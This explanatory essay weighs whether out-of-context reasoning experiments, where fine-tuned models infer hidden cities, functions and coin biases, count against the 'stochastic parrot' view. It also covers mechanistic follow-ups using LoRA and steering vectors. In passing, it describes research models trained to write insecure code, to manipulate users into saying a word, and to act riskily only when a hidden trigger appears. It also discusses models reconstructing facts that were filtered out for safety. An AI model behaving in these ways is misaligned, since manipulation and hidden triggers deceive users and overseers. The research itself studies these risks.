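# "Connecting the Dots" as evidence against the stochastic-parrot view of language models

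## What the stochastic-parrot claim says and what could count against it

"Stochastic parrot" is a critical name for a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. "Stochastic" means random, and a parrot repeats speech it does not understand. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their coauthors Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell coined the phrase in 2021. It has become shorthand for the view that LLMs produce language without understanding it.

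*Connecting the Dots* (Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and coauthors, 2024) trained language models on scattered observations and found that the models could state the hidden fact behind them, though no training document stated it. The paper is about AI safety and does not cite the parrot paper, so any rebuttal is an inference that readers draw from its results. How good that inference is depends on which claim "stochastic parrot" refers to, since people have used the phrase for several.

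### How a language model learns

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, so that the token that actually comes next in the training text gets a higher probability. Specifically, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t in that text, where xₜ is the token at position t. To generate text, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

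*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) traces the task of predicting text to a proposal by Claude Shannon in 1949. The n-gram models that followed predicted each word from the words just before it, usually five or fewer. Transformers, the network design behind present LLMs, take in far longer stretches of text, and they kept improving as developers made them larger. OpenAI's GPT-3, one of the models the paper discusses, had 175 billion weights and was trained on 570 gigabytes of text.

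Pretraining is the first round of training, on a vast body of text. Fine-tuning trains the same model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, and can use the same prediction task. Chatbot developers also have people rate the model's answers, then adjust the weights to make the preferred answers more likely.

In in-context learning, a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Given three English words with their French translations, for example, it translates a fourth. The pattern does not carry over to a new conversation. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each step becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. Both make it easier to combine pieces of evidence, because the pieces appear together in the text. A model that combines facts from separate training documents, with none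 of them in the prompt, has to rely on its weights alone.

### The definition and the argument behind it

In 2021, Bender and colleagues defined a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities about how the forms combine but "without any reference to meaning". They argue that such a system produces text without any intent to communicate, any model of the world or any model of the reader's mind, because its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. They attribute any apparent coherence in the text to the reader, because people who know a language form a picture of the person addressing them, even when there is no such person.

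The definition takes up one sentence of a fourteen-page paper that is mainly about the harms of ever larger models. Bender (2025) summarized these on a lecture slide: environmental impact, financial cost, poorly documented datasets full of dominant viewpoints, and synthetic text that can reproduce oppression or mislead people. One of the paper's examples is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". The parrot metaphor is part of this argument because fluent text can lead readers to assume that someone is accountable for it.

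*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* relies on Bender and Koller (2020), *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), for the premise that a language model has no access to meaning. Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to evoke. Understanding means recovering i from e. A second relation, C, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, which stays constant from one use to the next. Conventional meanings need an interpretation, for instance some way of testing them for truth against a model of the world. A corpus of text contains only the expressions, so a system that learns from the corpus alone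 gets no signal about either relation, and more text of the same kind would not supply one.

Their best-known illustration is an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages over an undersea cable. The octopus, which is brilliant at statistics but has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus can only repeat something B used to say in similar-looking exchanges, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what sticks or bears are, and the deception fails. Until then, A had been supplying the meaning for both of them. Their paper also includes responses to the bear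 emergency from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, one of which suggested punching the bear and running to the store.

They also made a prediction about arithmetic that was easier to check. They had GPT-2 continue the words "Three plus five equals" five times. Its answers were seven, six, ten and five, and once it produced a story with no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict strings. The prediction was wrong. GPT-3, which in its original form was a pure language model in this sense, could already add two-digit numbers in 2020 when the prompt contained a few worked examples. Current models routinely complete the sentence correctly.

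It is less clear what the mistake proves. A model could have copied "three plus five equals eight" from a web page, in which case the test didn't require it to understand meaning. Copying is a weaker explanation for sums with longer numbers, because most of those have never been written down. But Bender and Koller also had a more general reply, which they had already used for translation. They wrote that if a model trained only on unpaired texts in two languages translated as well as one trained on matched translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. Anyone who reasons this way can discount any success by deciding afterwards that the task required only form.

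They limited the argument to systems trained on form alone, and they accept that a model might learn some aspects of meaning from datasets that label how two texts relate. They also accept that a collection of computer programs contains a little grounding if it includes tests pairing inputs with correct outputs, provided the learner can identify and interpret those tests. Today's chatbots are not trained on form alone, because they are also tuned on human ratings. According to The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the phrase "stochastic parrot" described models trained only to predict the next token, at a time when fine-tuning for specific tasks was just beginning, and those models were nothing like current ones.

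### What the authors say now

The coauthors' views have since diverged. In a March 2026 blog post, Mitchell wrote that LLMs are not designed to reproduce text verbatim. She says a model draws on learned statistical representations and parrots shorter spans of text, according to how probable they are as a continuation. She distinguishes LLMs from broader "AI systems", which she does not consider stochastic parrots. She presents the phrase as a guard against the habit of inferring a humanlike mind from humanlike text.

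Bender (2026) concedes less. She writes in *Artificial Intelligence* that an LLM models the distribution of word forms in text, and that people use it to repeatedly output likely next words. She suggests that testers who report reasoning may be misreading that process. Claims of capability extrapolate from a finite set of test questions, and she considers them unsupported without a theory of how the system beats random guessing. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports that she told an audience at Harvey Mudd College that an LLM's correct output is correct "just by chance", like a Magic 8 Ball's.

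Salvaggio (2026), an artist and writer sympathetic to the claim, finds its original wording too strong in places. He grants that the training data is full of people sharing thoughts with listeners, but argues that it lacks the intent behind their words. He objects most to the denial that the text rests on any model of the reader, since an industry uses human feedback to calibrate these systems to an imagined reader. His narrower version of the claim is that these systems produce fluent text with no informed intention behind it and operate without accountability.

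### Three readings and their tests

The disagreement is easier to follow if the claim is split into three.

On the *recombination reading*, a model only rearranges stretches of text it has seen. The stretches must have some minimum length, because every writer rearranges single words, and at that level the claim rules nothing out. The claim also doesn't mean that an LLM is a table of which word tends to follow which. Bender and colleagues describe the move from n-grams to Transformers as a series of large steps, and they never equate the two. A true statement by a model would count against the recombination reading if it appeared in no training text and nobody could assemble it from passages that do appear.

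An experiment can look for that, but only if the experimenter knows what the training data contains. Nobody knows this for a web-sized corpus, and the 2021 paper itself warns of datasets too large to document after the fact. Fine-tuning offers a way around the problem because researchers can write the smaller dataset themselves and make sure the answer is nowhere in it, as Treutlein and his coauthors did.

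On the *brittleness reading*, a model's apparent competence is shallow and fails away from its training data. There was good evidence for this in 2020. Bender and Koller cite two studies of BERT, a language model from Google. BERT did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments, but its score fell to chance when researchers added copies of the questions with one piece negated, so that telltale words no longer gave the answer away. It did significantly worse than chance on another test, designed so that a shortcut based on overlapping words would fail.

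If a model keeps its performance under tests like these, that counts against the brittleness reading, and such tests are routine. But each result applies only to one model and one kind of change. BERT's failures are no evidence about a model trained six years later, and passing one test does not guarantee passing the next. If Bender meant her Magic 8 Ball remark literally, any score reliably better than guessing refutes it. She may have meant instead that next-word training does not aim at truth, so that a true answer is a by-product. Better scores would not count against that version. Her demand for a theory of how the system works is more useful here, since it implies that evidence about a model's internal workings could succeed where test results do not.

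The *meaning reading* is the hardest to test. On this reading, a model handles linguistic form without meaning or communicative intent, however well it performs. The claim still had empirical content in 2020, when Bender and Koller expected a system trained only on form to fail a sufficiently sensitive test, and their octopus to be found out eventually. A model's successes can therefore count against the claim, unless one accepts their reply about translation. The 2021 paper's version is even harder to measure. In a footnote, the paper proposes to distinguish communicative intent from mere steering of a model's output by asking whether the system, or the organization deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. Training experiments have no bearing on that question, because it is about institutions.

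Experiments might still count against one part of the meaning reading. Bender and Koller deny that a network's internal representations are conventional meanings, arguing that they lack interpretations. That argument would be weaker if researchers found an internal state that stood for a particular fact and could change the model's answers by altering that state. Such a finding would not affect the claim that language models lack communicative intent.

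People also use "stochastic parrot" to mean that a model with fixed weights cannot revise its beliefs, that it has no goals of its own, or that it is not conscious. Fine-tuning experiments have some bearing on the first claim, because fine-tuning changes the weights, but almost none on the other two.

People have also used the phrase to dismiss concern about advanced AI. According to Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab*, it caught on particularly among people who wanted to play down what ChatGPT and similar products could do. The podcast host Duran (2026) promoted *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* as covering both Gebru's account of what LLMs "actually are" and whether talk of a superintelligence that will save or end the world is a marketing scheme. The Argument replies that one critic's dismissals of this sort left the public far less able to understand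 what is happening in AI. The meaning reading offers no reassurance, because a system could lack communicative intent and still be highly capable or, as the 2021 paper warned, do serious damage. The recombination and brittleness readings would offer some, since each limits what a model can do.

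## The fine-tuning experiments and their results

Developers can try to make a language model safer by filtering dangerous facts, such as how to synthesize a pathogen, out of its training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could still infer a missing fact from hints scattered across the remaining documents. In a 2024 podcast interview, *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans compared this filtering to crossing out secrets in classified papers. A detective who read thousands of these papers might work out what was crossed out. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, treat filtering as more durable than making a model unlearn facts after pretraining, and they tried to strengthen it by also suppressing the knowledge during pretraining.

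Treutlein and his coauthors did not test filtering itself, only whether fine-tuned models could state hidden facts that the researchers had chosen.

### The definition

The experimenters choose a latent z, the hidden fact, from a set Z of possibilities. A function φ_T produces training documents that depend on z, and the experimenters fine-tune the model on a sample d₁, …, dₙ from φ_T(z). Another function, φ_E, produces test questions that depend on the same z but differ in form from the documents. A model can do well on the questions only if it has learned z.

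A model that passes shows inductive out-of-context reasoning (OOCR). "Inductive" means the model has to combine many documents to find z, and "out-of-context" means none of those documents are in the prompt when it answers. The model also has to answer without chain of thought.

Evans (2026), in *Out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, uses the wider term "out-of-context reasoning" for any conclusion a model reaches through non-trivial reasoning that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, a model does this if it names the writer who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born without first writing down the year. Evans admits that researchers often can't be sure whether a model reasoned or had memorized the answer. Memorization is easier to rule out when the question is about a codename the researchers have just made up.

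### Finding a city from distances

In the *Locations* task, z is the real city that a codename such as "City 50337" stands for. One training document asks for the distance between Santiago and City 50337 and gives the answer as 11,800 kilometers. That puts the city on a circle around Santiago. The distance from a second known city gives another circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and the distance from a third city shows which point is correct. Each document contains only one distance or one compass direction, such as that City 50337 is north of Kinshasa.

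The researchers also added a random error of up to 200 kilometers either way to each distance and rounded the result to the nearest hundred, so each circle becomes a band at least 400 kilometers wide. Paris and London are about 340 kilometers apart, so three measurements may not be enough to distinguish them.

The hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The team fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, each with new codenames, on 25,225 examples, or 5,045 per city. When asked which city a codename stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average, not counting refusals. When choosing a common local food from five options, they gave the right answer a 57% probability, compared with 20% for random guessing. The wrong options came from neighboring countries. The fine-tuning data contained nothing about food, so the models had to combine the location they had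 learned with knowledge from pretraining.

The models' distance estimates were off by 283 kilometers on average for new cities at least 2,000 kilometers away. The estimates were worse for closer cities and for the distance between City 50337 and Paris. The researchers suspect that the models had trouble producing distances shorter than those in training, a problem that a person who knew City 50337 was Paris would not have had.

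Two features of the design made the task easier. The researchers told the model at the top of every example that the codenames stood for real cities. They also chose famous cities, because GPT-3.5 strongly favored them. When the hidden city was Ankara, the model answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. It may therefore have needed only to find the famous city that fit best, which takes much less precision than locating a point on a map.

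### Functions, coins and hidden bits

The *Functions* task does the same with arithmetic. The team gave random six-letter codenames to 19 functions, including x + 14, x mod 2 (the remainder after dividing by two) and ⌊x/3⌋ (x divided by three, rounded down). The models trained on 96,000 short Python programs, about half of which print one function's output for one input between −99 and 98. A single input-output pair does not determine the function. For example, an input of 19 with an output of 6 fits both ⌊x/3⌋ and x − 13.

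The fine-tuned models could write correct Python definitions for most of the simple functions. They could also find an input that would produce a given output, although they had been trained only to predict outputs from inputs. But their accuracy varied oddly between similar functions. The models defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time and x + 5 essentially never. Instead of x + 5, they often wrote x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3, which is the right kind of function with the wrong constant. They also did poorly on functions that both multiply and add.

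Combining functions was harder still. The models practiced this with eight of the functions in the other half of the training programs, and the researchers then tested them on the rest. The models beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points at composition (feeding one function's output into another) and by 20 points at adding or subtracting two outputs.

In *Mixture of Functions*, the latent is a pair of functions without codenames. For each run, the team picked two functions from a set of five. Every document showed three input-output pairs from one of the two, with no hint that there was a second. The 20 GPT-3.5 models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. When asked to pick the two functions from a list of five, they did poorly, but better than the baseline.

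In *Coins*, each document reports one flip of one of four coins, which have codenames such as KLS. Two coins are fair, one favors heads and one favors tails. The biased coins land on their favored side with probability 0.7 in half of the runs and 0.8 in the other half. One flip is very weak evidence about which it is. After n flips, the expected number of heads for a coin that favors heads is either 0.7n or 0.8n, a difference of 0.1n. Random variation has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 × n) ≈ 0.458√n in one case and √(0.8 × 0.2 × n) = 0.4√n in the other. To be wrong only 10% of the time, a cutoff between the two averages has to lie about 1.28 standard deviations from each. So

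0.1n = 1.28 × (0.458 + 0.4) × √n,

which gives n ≈ 121. The researchers did the calculation with exact binomial probabilities and got 122 flips, or 200 for an error rate of 5%. Their training data had 1,500 flips per coin, which is ample if a model can add them up.

The researchers then asked each model whether a biased coin's probability of heads was 0.7 or 0.8. All the models preferred 0.8, regardless of which coin they had trained on, but those trained on a 0.8 coin preferred it more strongly. The strength of the preference showed which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and 8 of 8 for GPT-4, so the models had retained the information. They had also learned exaggerated biases, predicting that a 0.8 coin would land heads more than 90% of the time. GPT-3.5 could tell which way a coin was biased but failed to distinguish biased coins from fair ones, whereas GPT-4 did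 well at both.

In *Parity Learning*, eight variables have hidden values, four equal to 1 and four equal to 0. Each of the 32,000 documents states only whether the sum of four to six of them is odd or even. When asked directly for a variable's value, GPT-3.5 gave the correct one 80% probability on average, against 50% for guessing. It could also use the values in other calculations. Two sizes of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, beat the baseline too, after training on 12 times as many examples.

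Some documents in this task reveal a variable's value on their own, which weakens the evidence that the models combined documents. The researchers allowed the same variable to occur more than once in a sum. In A + A + B + B + C, the repeated variables cancel, leaving the value of C. A count of the possible combinations shows that about 18% of the five-variable sums determine a single variable in this way.

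### What the controls exclude

To keep the models from practicing the test questions, the researchers left questions about a city's name or a function's definition out of the training data. The only exception was the practice at combining functions. Some parity tests included worked examples in the prompt, but these used other variables and served only to show the format of the answer.

A known city close to the hidden one could also have revealed its identity. If a document had said that City 50337 was 20 kilometers from Versailles, the model would have had little to infer, so every known city was at least 2,000 kilometers from the hidden one. Web pages list the distances between major cities, and without the random error added to the distances, a model that had memorized those lists could have looked for an exact match.

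Lucky guessing is a more serious worry, because a model might answer "Paris" to any question about an unnamed city. For questions without answer options, the researchers measured how often a model gave each correct answer when the codenames in the questions were shuffled. A model that always said "Paris" would score no better with the right codename than with a random one. With five cities, this baseline cannot average more than 20%, well below the 56% the models achieved. For multiple-choice questions about cities, the researchers compared the models with one that had not been fine-tuned.

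Functions such as x + 14 are so simple that pretraining data probably contains many worked examples. The researchers repeated the task with constants drawn at random between −1,000 and 1,000 and inputs between about −2,000 and 2,000. The models could still write definitions for functions such as x + 883, which must have far fewer worked examples on the web.

*Mixture of Functions* tests whether the model needs a codename as a label to attach the fact to. The task provides no such label, and the models still beat the baseline. In the 2024 interview, Evans said that the task was meant to rule out explanations that depend on such a label, not to impress anyone. The task doesn't remove every cue, though. Before asking which functions were in use, the researchers inserted a training-style prompt with the answers blanked out, because this improved the results.

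Finally, a model might memorize the training documents, recall them when asked, and only then work out the answer. "Connecting the Dots" tested this by putting up to 200 of the documents in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that had not been fine-tuned, again without chain of thought. On *Locations*, *Coins* and *Parity Learning*, the model essentially failed to beat the baseline. A model that can't solve the problem with the documents in its prompt is unlikely to solve it by recalling them, so the fine-tuned models probably learned the latent during training. This reasoning doesn't apply to the two function tasks, where examples in the prompt did help.

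This comparison does not show that fine-tuning is better than in-context learning in general. Fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant documents, and the researchers chose tasks to demonstrate OOCR without trying to optimize prompting. They saw little or no improvement between 10 and 200 in-context examples, which suggests that having fewer examples was not the main problem. With the distances in the prompt, the stronger model GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 but worse than the fine-tuned models.

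### The argument against the recombination reading

The *Locations* result counts against the idea that a model only rearranges text it has seen. The argument has five steps:

1. The researchers drew new codenames at random for each run, so pretraining cannot explain why the models matched them to the right cities.
2. No fine-tuning document makes the match either. None of them puts "City 50337" together with "Paris".
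3. Someone who rearranged the available text could produce "City 50337 is Paris", but could just as easily produce "City 50337 is Tokyo".
4. The models give the true answer much more often than the shuffled-codename baseline.
5. Only the distances and directions, taken together, favor the true answer. The models' answers therefore depend on a fact that no document states and that they had to extract from many documents.

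The model may work partly by matching its noisy distances for City 50337 to the known distances for Paris in the pretraining data's distance tables, as a defender of the recombination reading could argue. But this would still require inference from evidence, because a single noisy distance fits many cities and the model would have to compare many distances to find the city that fits them best.

The coins avoid this objection, since no web page lists the bias of a coin called KLS. A stochastic parrot as Bender and her coauthors define it could learn to print "H" 80% of the time, because that is only a probability of one form following another. But that probability wouldn't lead it to favor the right answer when asked in different words whether 100 flips gave 70 heads or 80. The models did favor it, but so slightly that the difference only showed when the researchers compared models. The city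 result is much larger, but pretraining could have contributed more to it.

Another reply is that the model already had a concept of Paris and only had to connect the codename to it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports some support for this. Even so, the model had to select the right concept, and no passage in its training data was enough to identify it.

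### Limits of the results

Treutlein and colleagues presented the paper in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Newer models have since replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

The results were unreliable, varying between runs and with the wording of the prompt, especially on *Mixture of Functions*. The models were also much better at predicting more data like their training data than at stating the latent information behind it, which is the kind of weakness we would expect if their ability to infer that information were brittle.

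A co-author later found a correlation of only about 0.16, across models and functions, between predicting a function's outputs for inputs outside the training range and defining the function correctly. One model predicted 82% of such outputs correctly for the function 1.75x, yet its definitions included 2x and 3.5x. The co-author thought the wrong predictions often looked like noise or calculation slips, which could explain part of the weak correlation. Still, a model's stated definition does not reliably describe how it computes its predictions.

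The evidence on model size is limited. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, even though the researchers had chosen the training settings for GPT-3.5. On three of those tasks, GPT-4 was no better at the training task itself, so the improvement did not come only from learning the data more accurately. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and OpenAI may have built or fine-tuned them differently. Of the Llama models, the larger was better at using the hidden values in some other tasks, but the smaller was better at stating them.

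The datasets were also artificial. The researchers wrote every document to carry information about the latents, whereas in real pretraining data a hint about a censored fact would be buried among documents on other subjects. They note that the greater variety of real data might also help a model infer the fact. On balance, Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to reconstruct facts in situations that matter for safety, because doing so would require much more complex inferences than identifying a famous city.

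## What fine-tuning changes inside the model

When "Connecting the Dots" came out in 2024, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected on the forum LessWrong that the models had inferred less than it seemed. GPT-4 can discuss the function x − 176 in a prompt, so the model must already be able to represent it internally. Before fine-tuning, a codename such as "rkadzu" has no special connection to that representation. Each training example strengthens the connection a little, because activating the representation helps the model predict the right output. After thousands of examples, the codename activates it reliably, and the model can answer questions about rkadzu using abilities it already had. Byrnes thought "reasoning" was a dubious word for this, since fine-tuning had only added a connection.

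Byrnes was asking how much of the result came from fine-tuning, and in his answer he assumed that pretraining had already given the model concepts it could use in new ways. He was not defending the parrot claim, since he considers it obvious that language models can represent things found nowhere in their training data, such as Gandalf as a Martian pirate.

The interviewer in *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning* put the objection to Evans, who replied that the models had learned a wide range of functions and that *Mixture of Functions* has no codename to connect to anything. Neither point weakens Byrnes's account much. Byrnes never said that the model had seen each function before, and he suggested that the prompt's format could take the place of a codename in the mixture task. Evans himself thought it plausible that a model comes to represent a codename much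 as it would represent "3x + 1".

Evans's better reply was that the models predicted outputs far more reliably than they could state the function. If learning the task only meant connecting a codename to a concept the model could already put into words, the two abilities should have improved together.

Thane Ruthenis, another participant in the discussion, agreed with Byrnes about the single step but found it more alarming, because once training has created one pattern, further training can build on it until the model has learned things far removed from any document. The 2024 experiments did not test this. Ruthenis was also struck that the models could write definitions of functions when they had been trained only to give outputs. Byrnes replied that pretraining explains this too, because a model that can write down the function it represents will be better at predicting code and math homework.

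Before the experiments, Evans informally asked alignment researchers whether they would work, and for most of the results the researchers said no. Byrnes's explanation came after the experiments. As Evans noted, a model might not use a possible way to reach the answer, so someone had to look inside a model to find out whether it did.

### One direction in the model's activity

OpenAI does not publish GPT-3.5's weights, so outsiders could not examine what fine-tuning changed inside the model. In July 2025, Wang and colleagues repeated the *Locations* and *Functions* tasks on Gemma 3 12B, a Google model whose weights anyone can download. They also used two tasks in which a model learns to choose risky or safe options and then has to describe its own behavior.

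They fine-tuned the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the pretrained weights alone and trains a small add-on. Much of a network's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W. LoRA replaces Wx with

h = (W + (α/r)BA)x,

in the notation of Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. Training adjusts only the matrices A and B. The number α sets the strength of the add-on, and the rank r limits its complexity. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights, whereas an add-on of rank 64 has 64 × (4,000 + 4,000) = 512,000.

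The add-on's contribution, (α/r)BAx, depends on the input x. A steering vector is simpler because it is a list of numbers that researchers add to the model's internal activity unchanged, whatever the input. The vector performs no calculation itself, so it can change the model's answers only through how later layers process it.

Wang and colleagues put an add-on of rank 64 on a single layer and recorded its contribution at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage of naval history. They then computed the cosine similarity of all 780 pairs of contributions, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Nearly all the values were close to 1 or −1, so the add-on used roughly one direction across both texts, although its rank allowed 64 independent ones.

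The researchers next extracted that direction and added it to the original model at a fixed strength. On *Functions*, this also let the model identify the function. Adding the direction in early layers worked about as well as LoRA, but the results varied more and carried over less well to new questions. A fixed addition therefore explains much of LoRA's effect, though probably not all of it.

Finally, they replaced LoRA with a steering vector trained directly from random starting values. For *Locations* and *Functions*, they added the vector only at the tokens of the codename. On these tasks and the simpler of the two risk tasks, the vector did at least as well as LoRA. Adding a vector of a few thousand numbers at the codename was enough for the model to answer questions about a function it had seen only through its inputs and outputs.

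Wang and colleagues proposed a "fuzzy hypothesis" to explain this. They suggest that the original model already represents the hidden concept, that circuits for many tasks use that representation, and that fine-tuning finds a vector that pushes the model's activity toward it. Byrnes had guessed something similar, and the idea now has experimental support.

### Failures and unexplained vectors

Some of the findings fit the hypothesis less well. When the researchers applied LoRA to every layer, as is usual, the model almost completely failed the tests on *Locations* and *Functions*. Applying it to a single layer worked, but only for some layers. Layer 2 was best for the function 3x + 2 and layer 15 for Tokyo, though accuracy on Tokyo was still modest. The researchers suspect that training a single layer helps because it prevents overfitting. With more weights to adjust, a model may learn to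 predict distances in a way that doesn't help with other tasks. Connecting the codename to a general concept is then only one way to fit the training data, and training does not always find it. This somewhat supports the brittleness reading, and it could also explain why the models in the original experiments were so much better at predicting than at explaining.

The trained vectors are also puzzling. If "City 12345" stands for London, an obvious way to build a steering vector without training is to average the model's internal activity at the word "London" over many sentences, then subtract its activity at the codename. Adding this vector works well in early layers, but the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity to it. Repeating the training from different random starting points also produced vectors that did not resemble one another much.

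The researchers also fed each vector directly into the model's output stage to see which words it made most likely. For a model trained to play safe, the top words included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several other languages, but for Tokyo they were fragments such as "teger", along with "URI" and "engender". Many different vectors added at an early layer may lead later layers to the same concept. Wang and colleagues did not show this, so a shared concept of Tokyo remains an inference from the model's answers.

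A fixed vector can still produce behavior that depends on the input. In the harder risk task, the model had to choose risky options only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One vector at the last token did this almost perfectly on new examples. Preliminary evidence suggests the vector changed which earlier tokens the model attended to, so that the model picked up the trigger when there was one. However, neither the vector nor LoRA enabled the model to report that it had a trigger. The task therefore does not show whether some forms of OOCR need more than a steering vector.

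In November 2025, Bozoukov and colleagues extended the analysis to models that describe their own behavior after training. One model had learned to write insecure code, and others to manipulate a user into saying "ring" or "spring" without saying the word themselves. The table gives the share of answers that counted as correct self-description.

| Method | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
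|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| LoRA, rank 1, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Direction extracted from LoRA | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Steering vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

A constant push did nearly as well as the rank-1 add-on. This is more informative than finding a single direction, because a rank-1 add-on can push its matrix's output only along one line. The vectors were also specific to their tasks. Those for risky choices and insecure code were almost unrelated, and using one in place of the other lowered the score to between 0.10 and 0.22.

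A steering vector can also help for shallow reasons. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained vectors to improve a model's reasoning and obtained much of the gain that full fine-tuning gives. The vector in the last layer worked mostly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with a word such as "To" or "Step". So a vector's success doesn't by itself show that a model has a concept. The vectors for *Functions* are better evidence, because training them to predict a function's outputs also let the model describe the function in words and code, which a preference for certain opening words could not do.

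### What this means for the recombination reading

If Wang and colleagues are right, the inference made during fine-tuning was fairly small. Training only had to find the values of the vector that made the examples most probable. Pretraining had supplied everything else, including the knowledge of geography and arithmetic. Finding those values still takes evidence from many documents, but it means choosing among possibilities the model can already represent rather than forming a new theory.

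The same explanation counts against the recombination reading. The pretrained weights stayed frozen, so a vector trained on outputs could improve the model's definitions only if the model already used some common internal state for both. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, point out that the parrot view gives no reason to expect internal representations of concepts that generalize, or to expect that changing one token will affect others with related meanings. Wang and colleagues found effects of this kind.

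A defender of the stochastic-parrot view might reply that the vector makes the model treat "City 50337" as another spelling of "Paris" and then recombine text about Paris as usual. Swapping one name for another is indeed an operation on form, but the model still has to infer which name to swap in. The learned vectors also look nothing like the most literal version of the swap, which is the real name's vector minus the codename's.

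Bender has a different answer to the charge that parrots cannot produce anything new. She says in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025) that "stochastic" already allows for novelty, since it means the model repeats its training data with random variation. Random variation could explain why a sentence is new, but not why the models so often named the right city.

She also told TIME that nobody can expect a machine-learning system to learn "stuff that's not in its training data". The city experiment is a counterexample if "in its training data" means only what the data states. If the phrase also covers what the data implies, her remark applies to any learner, including people.

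### Extrapolation from training

In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) take a middle position that fits these findings rather well. They argue that language models extrapolate from priors, the expectations they acquired in training, and that the context determines which priors they use. Their example is the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". A model answers 12 because the examples have directed it to add one to each sum.

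They consider the answer 12 clear evidence against stochastic parrots, since 11 is by far the most common continuation of "8 + 3 =". But a language model's probabilities depend on the whole prompt, which may well make 12 the most likely next token, so the example refutes only a crude version of the claim. They also cite a more convincing experiment, in which Olsson and colleagues showed that models can continue repeated patterns of random tokens, which they cannot have memorized. Later work found that models do this less well when the tokens are rare in pretraining data, so even this ability seems to depend on priors.

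In OOCR, the prompt contains no evidence about the latent, so fine-tuning has to select the prior instead. This would explain why the models favored famous cities, such as Istanbul over Ankara. If this account is right, models should also fail where they have no suitable prior. Evans suggested an experiment that could test this. Researchers would first train a model to represent a complicated function it had handled badly, then check whether it had become better at inferring that function from examples. If a model could infer a latent that it had no prior way to represent, that would be strong evidence against both this explanation and Byrnes's. Without such a test, it is hard to say what the account rules out, because almost any success could count as extrapolation from something.

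Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues also claim that these abilities are predictable and do not extend to applying knowledge in truly new settings. Evans's informal poll suggests that OOCR, at least, was hard to predict. The group's evidence for the second claim is too old to show what current models cannot do. In one study they cite, GPT-4 solved 35.6% of a set of block-stacking problems, but almost none after the experimenters replaced terms such as "blue block" with arbitrary labels.

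### Does the codename refer to Paris?

On the meaning reading, a model that connects City 50337 to everything it associates with Paris may still have connected only forms with other forms. None of the parrot paper's authors appears to have replied to "Connecting the Dots" specifically, but Bender has described her general view in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*. She says that a language model has no access to communicative intent, and that it has only "a shadow" of conventional meaning, which it gets because words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. The city experiment suggests that this shadow is quite detailed, since a model identified a city from noisy distances. Bender could accept that, because the distances and everything the model had learned about Paris came from text.

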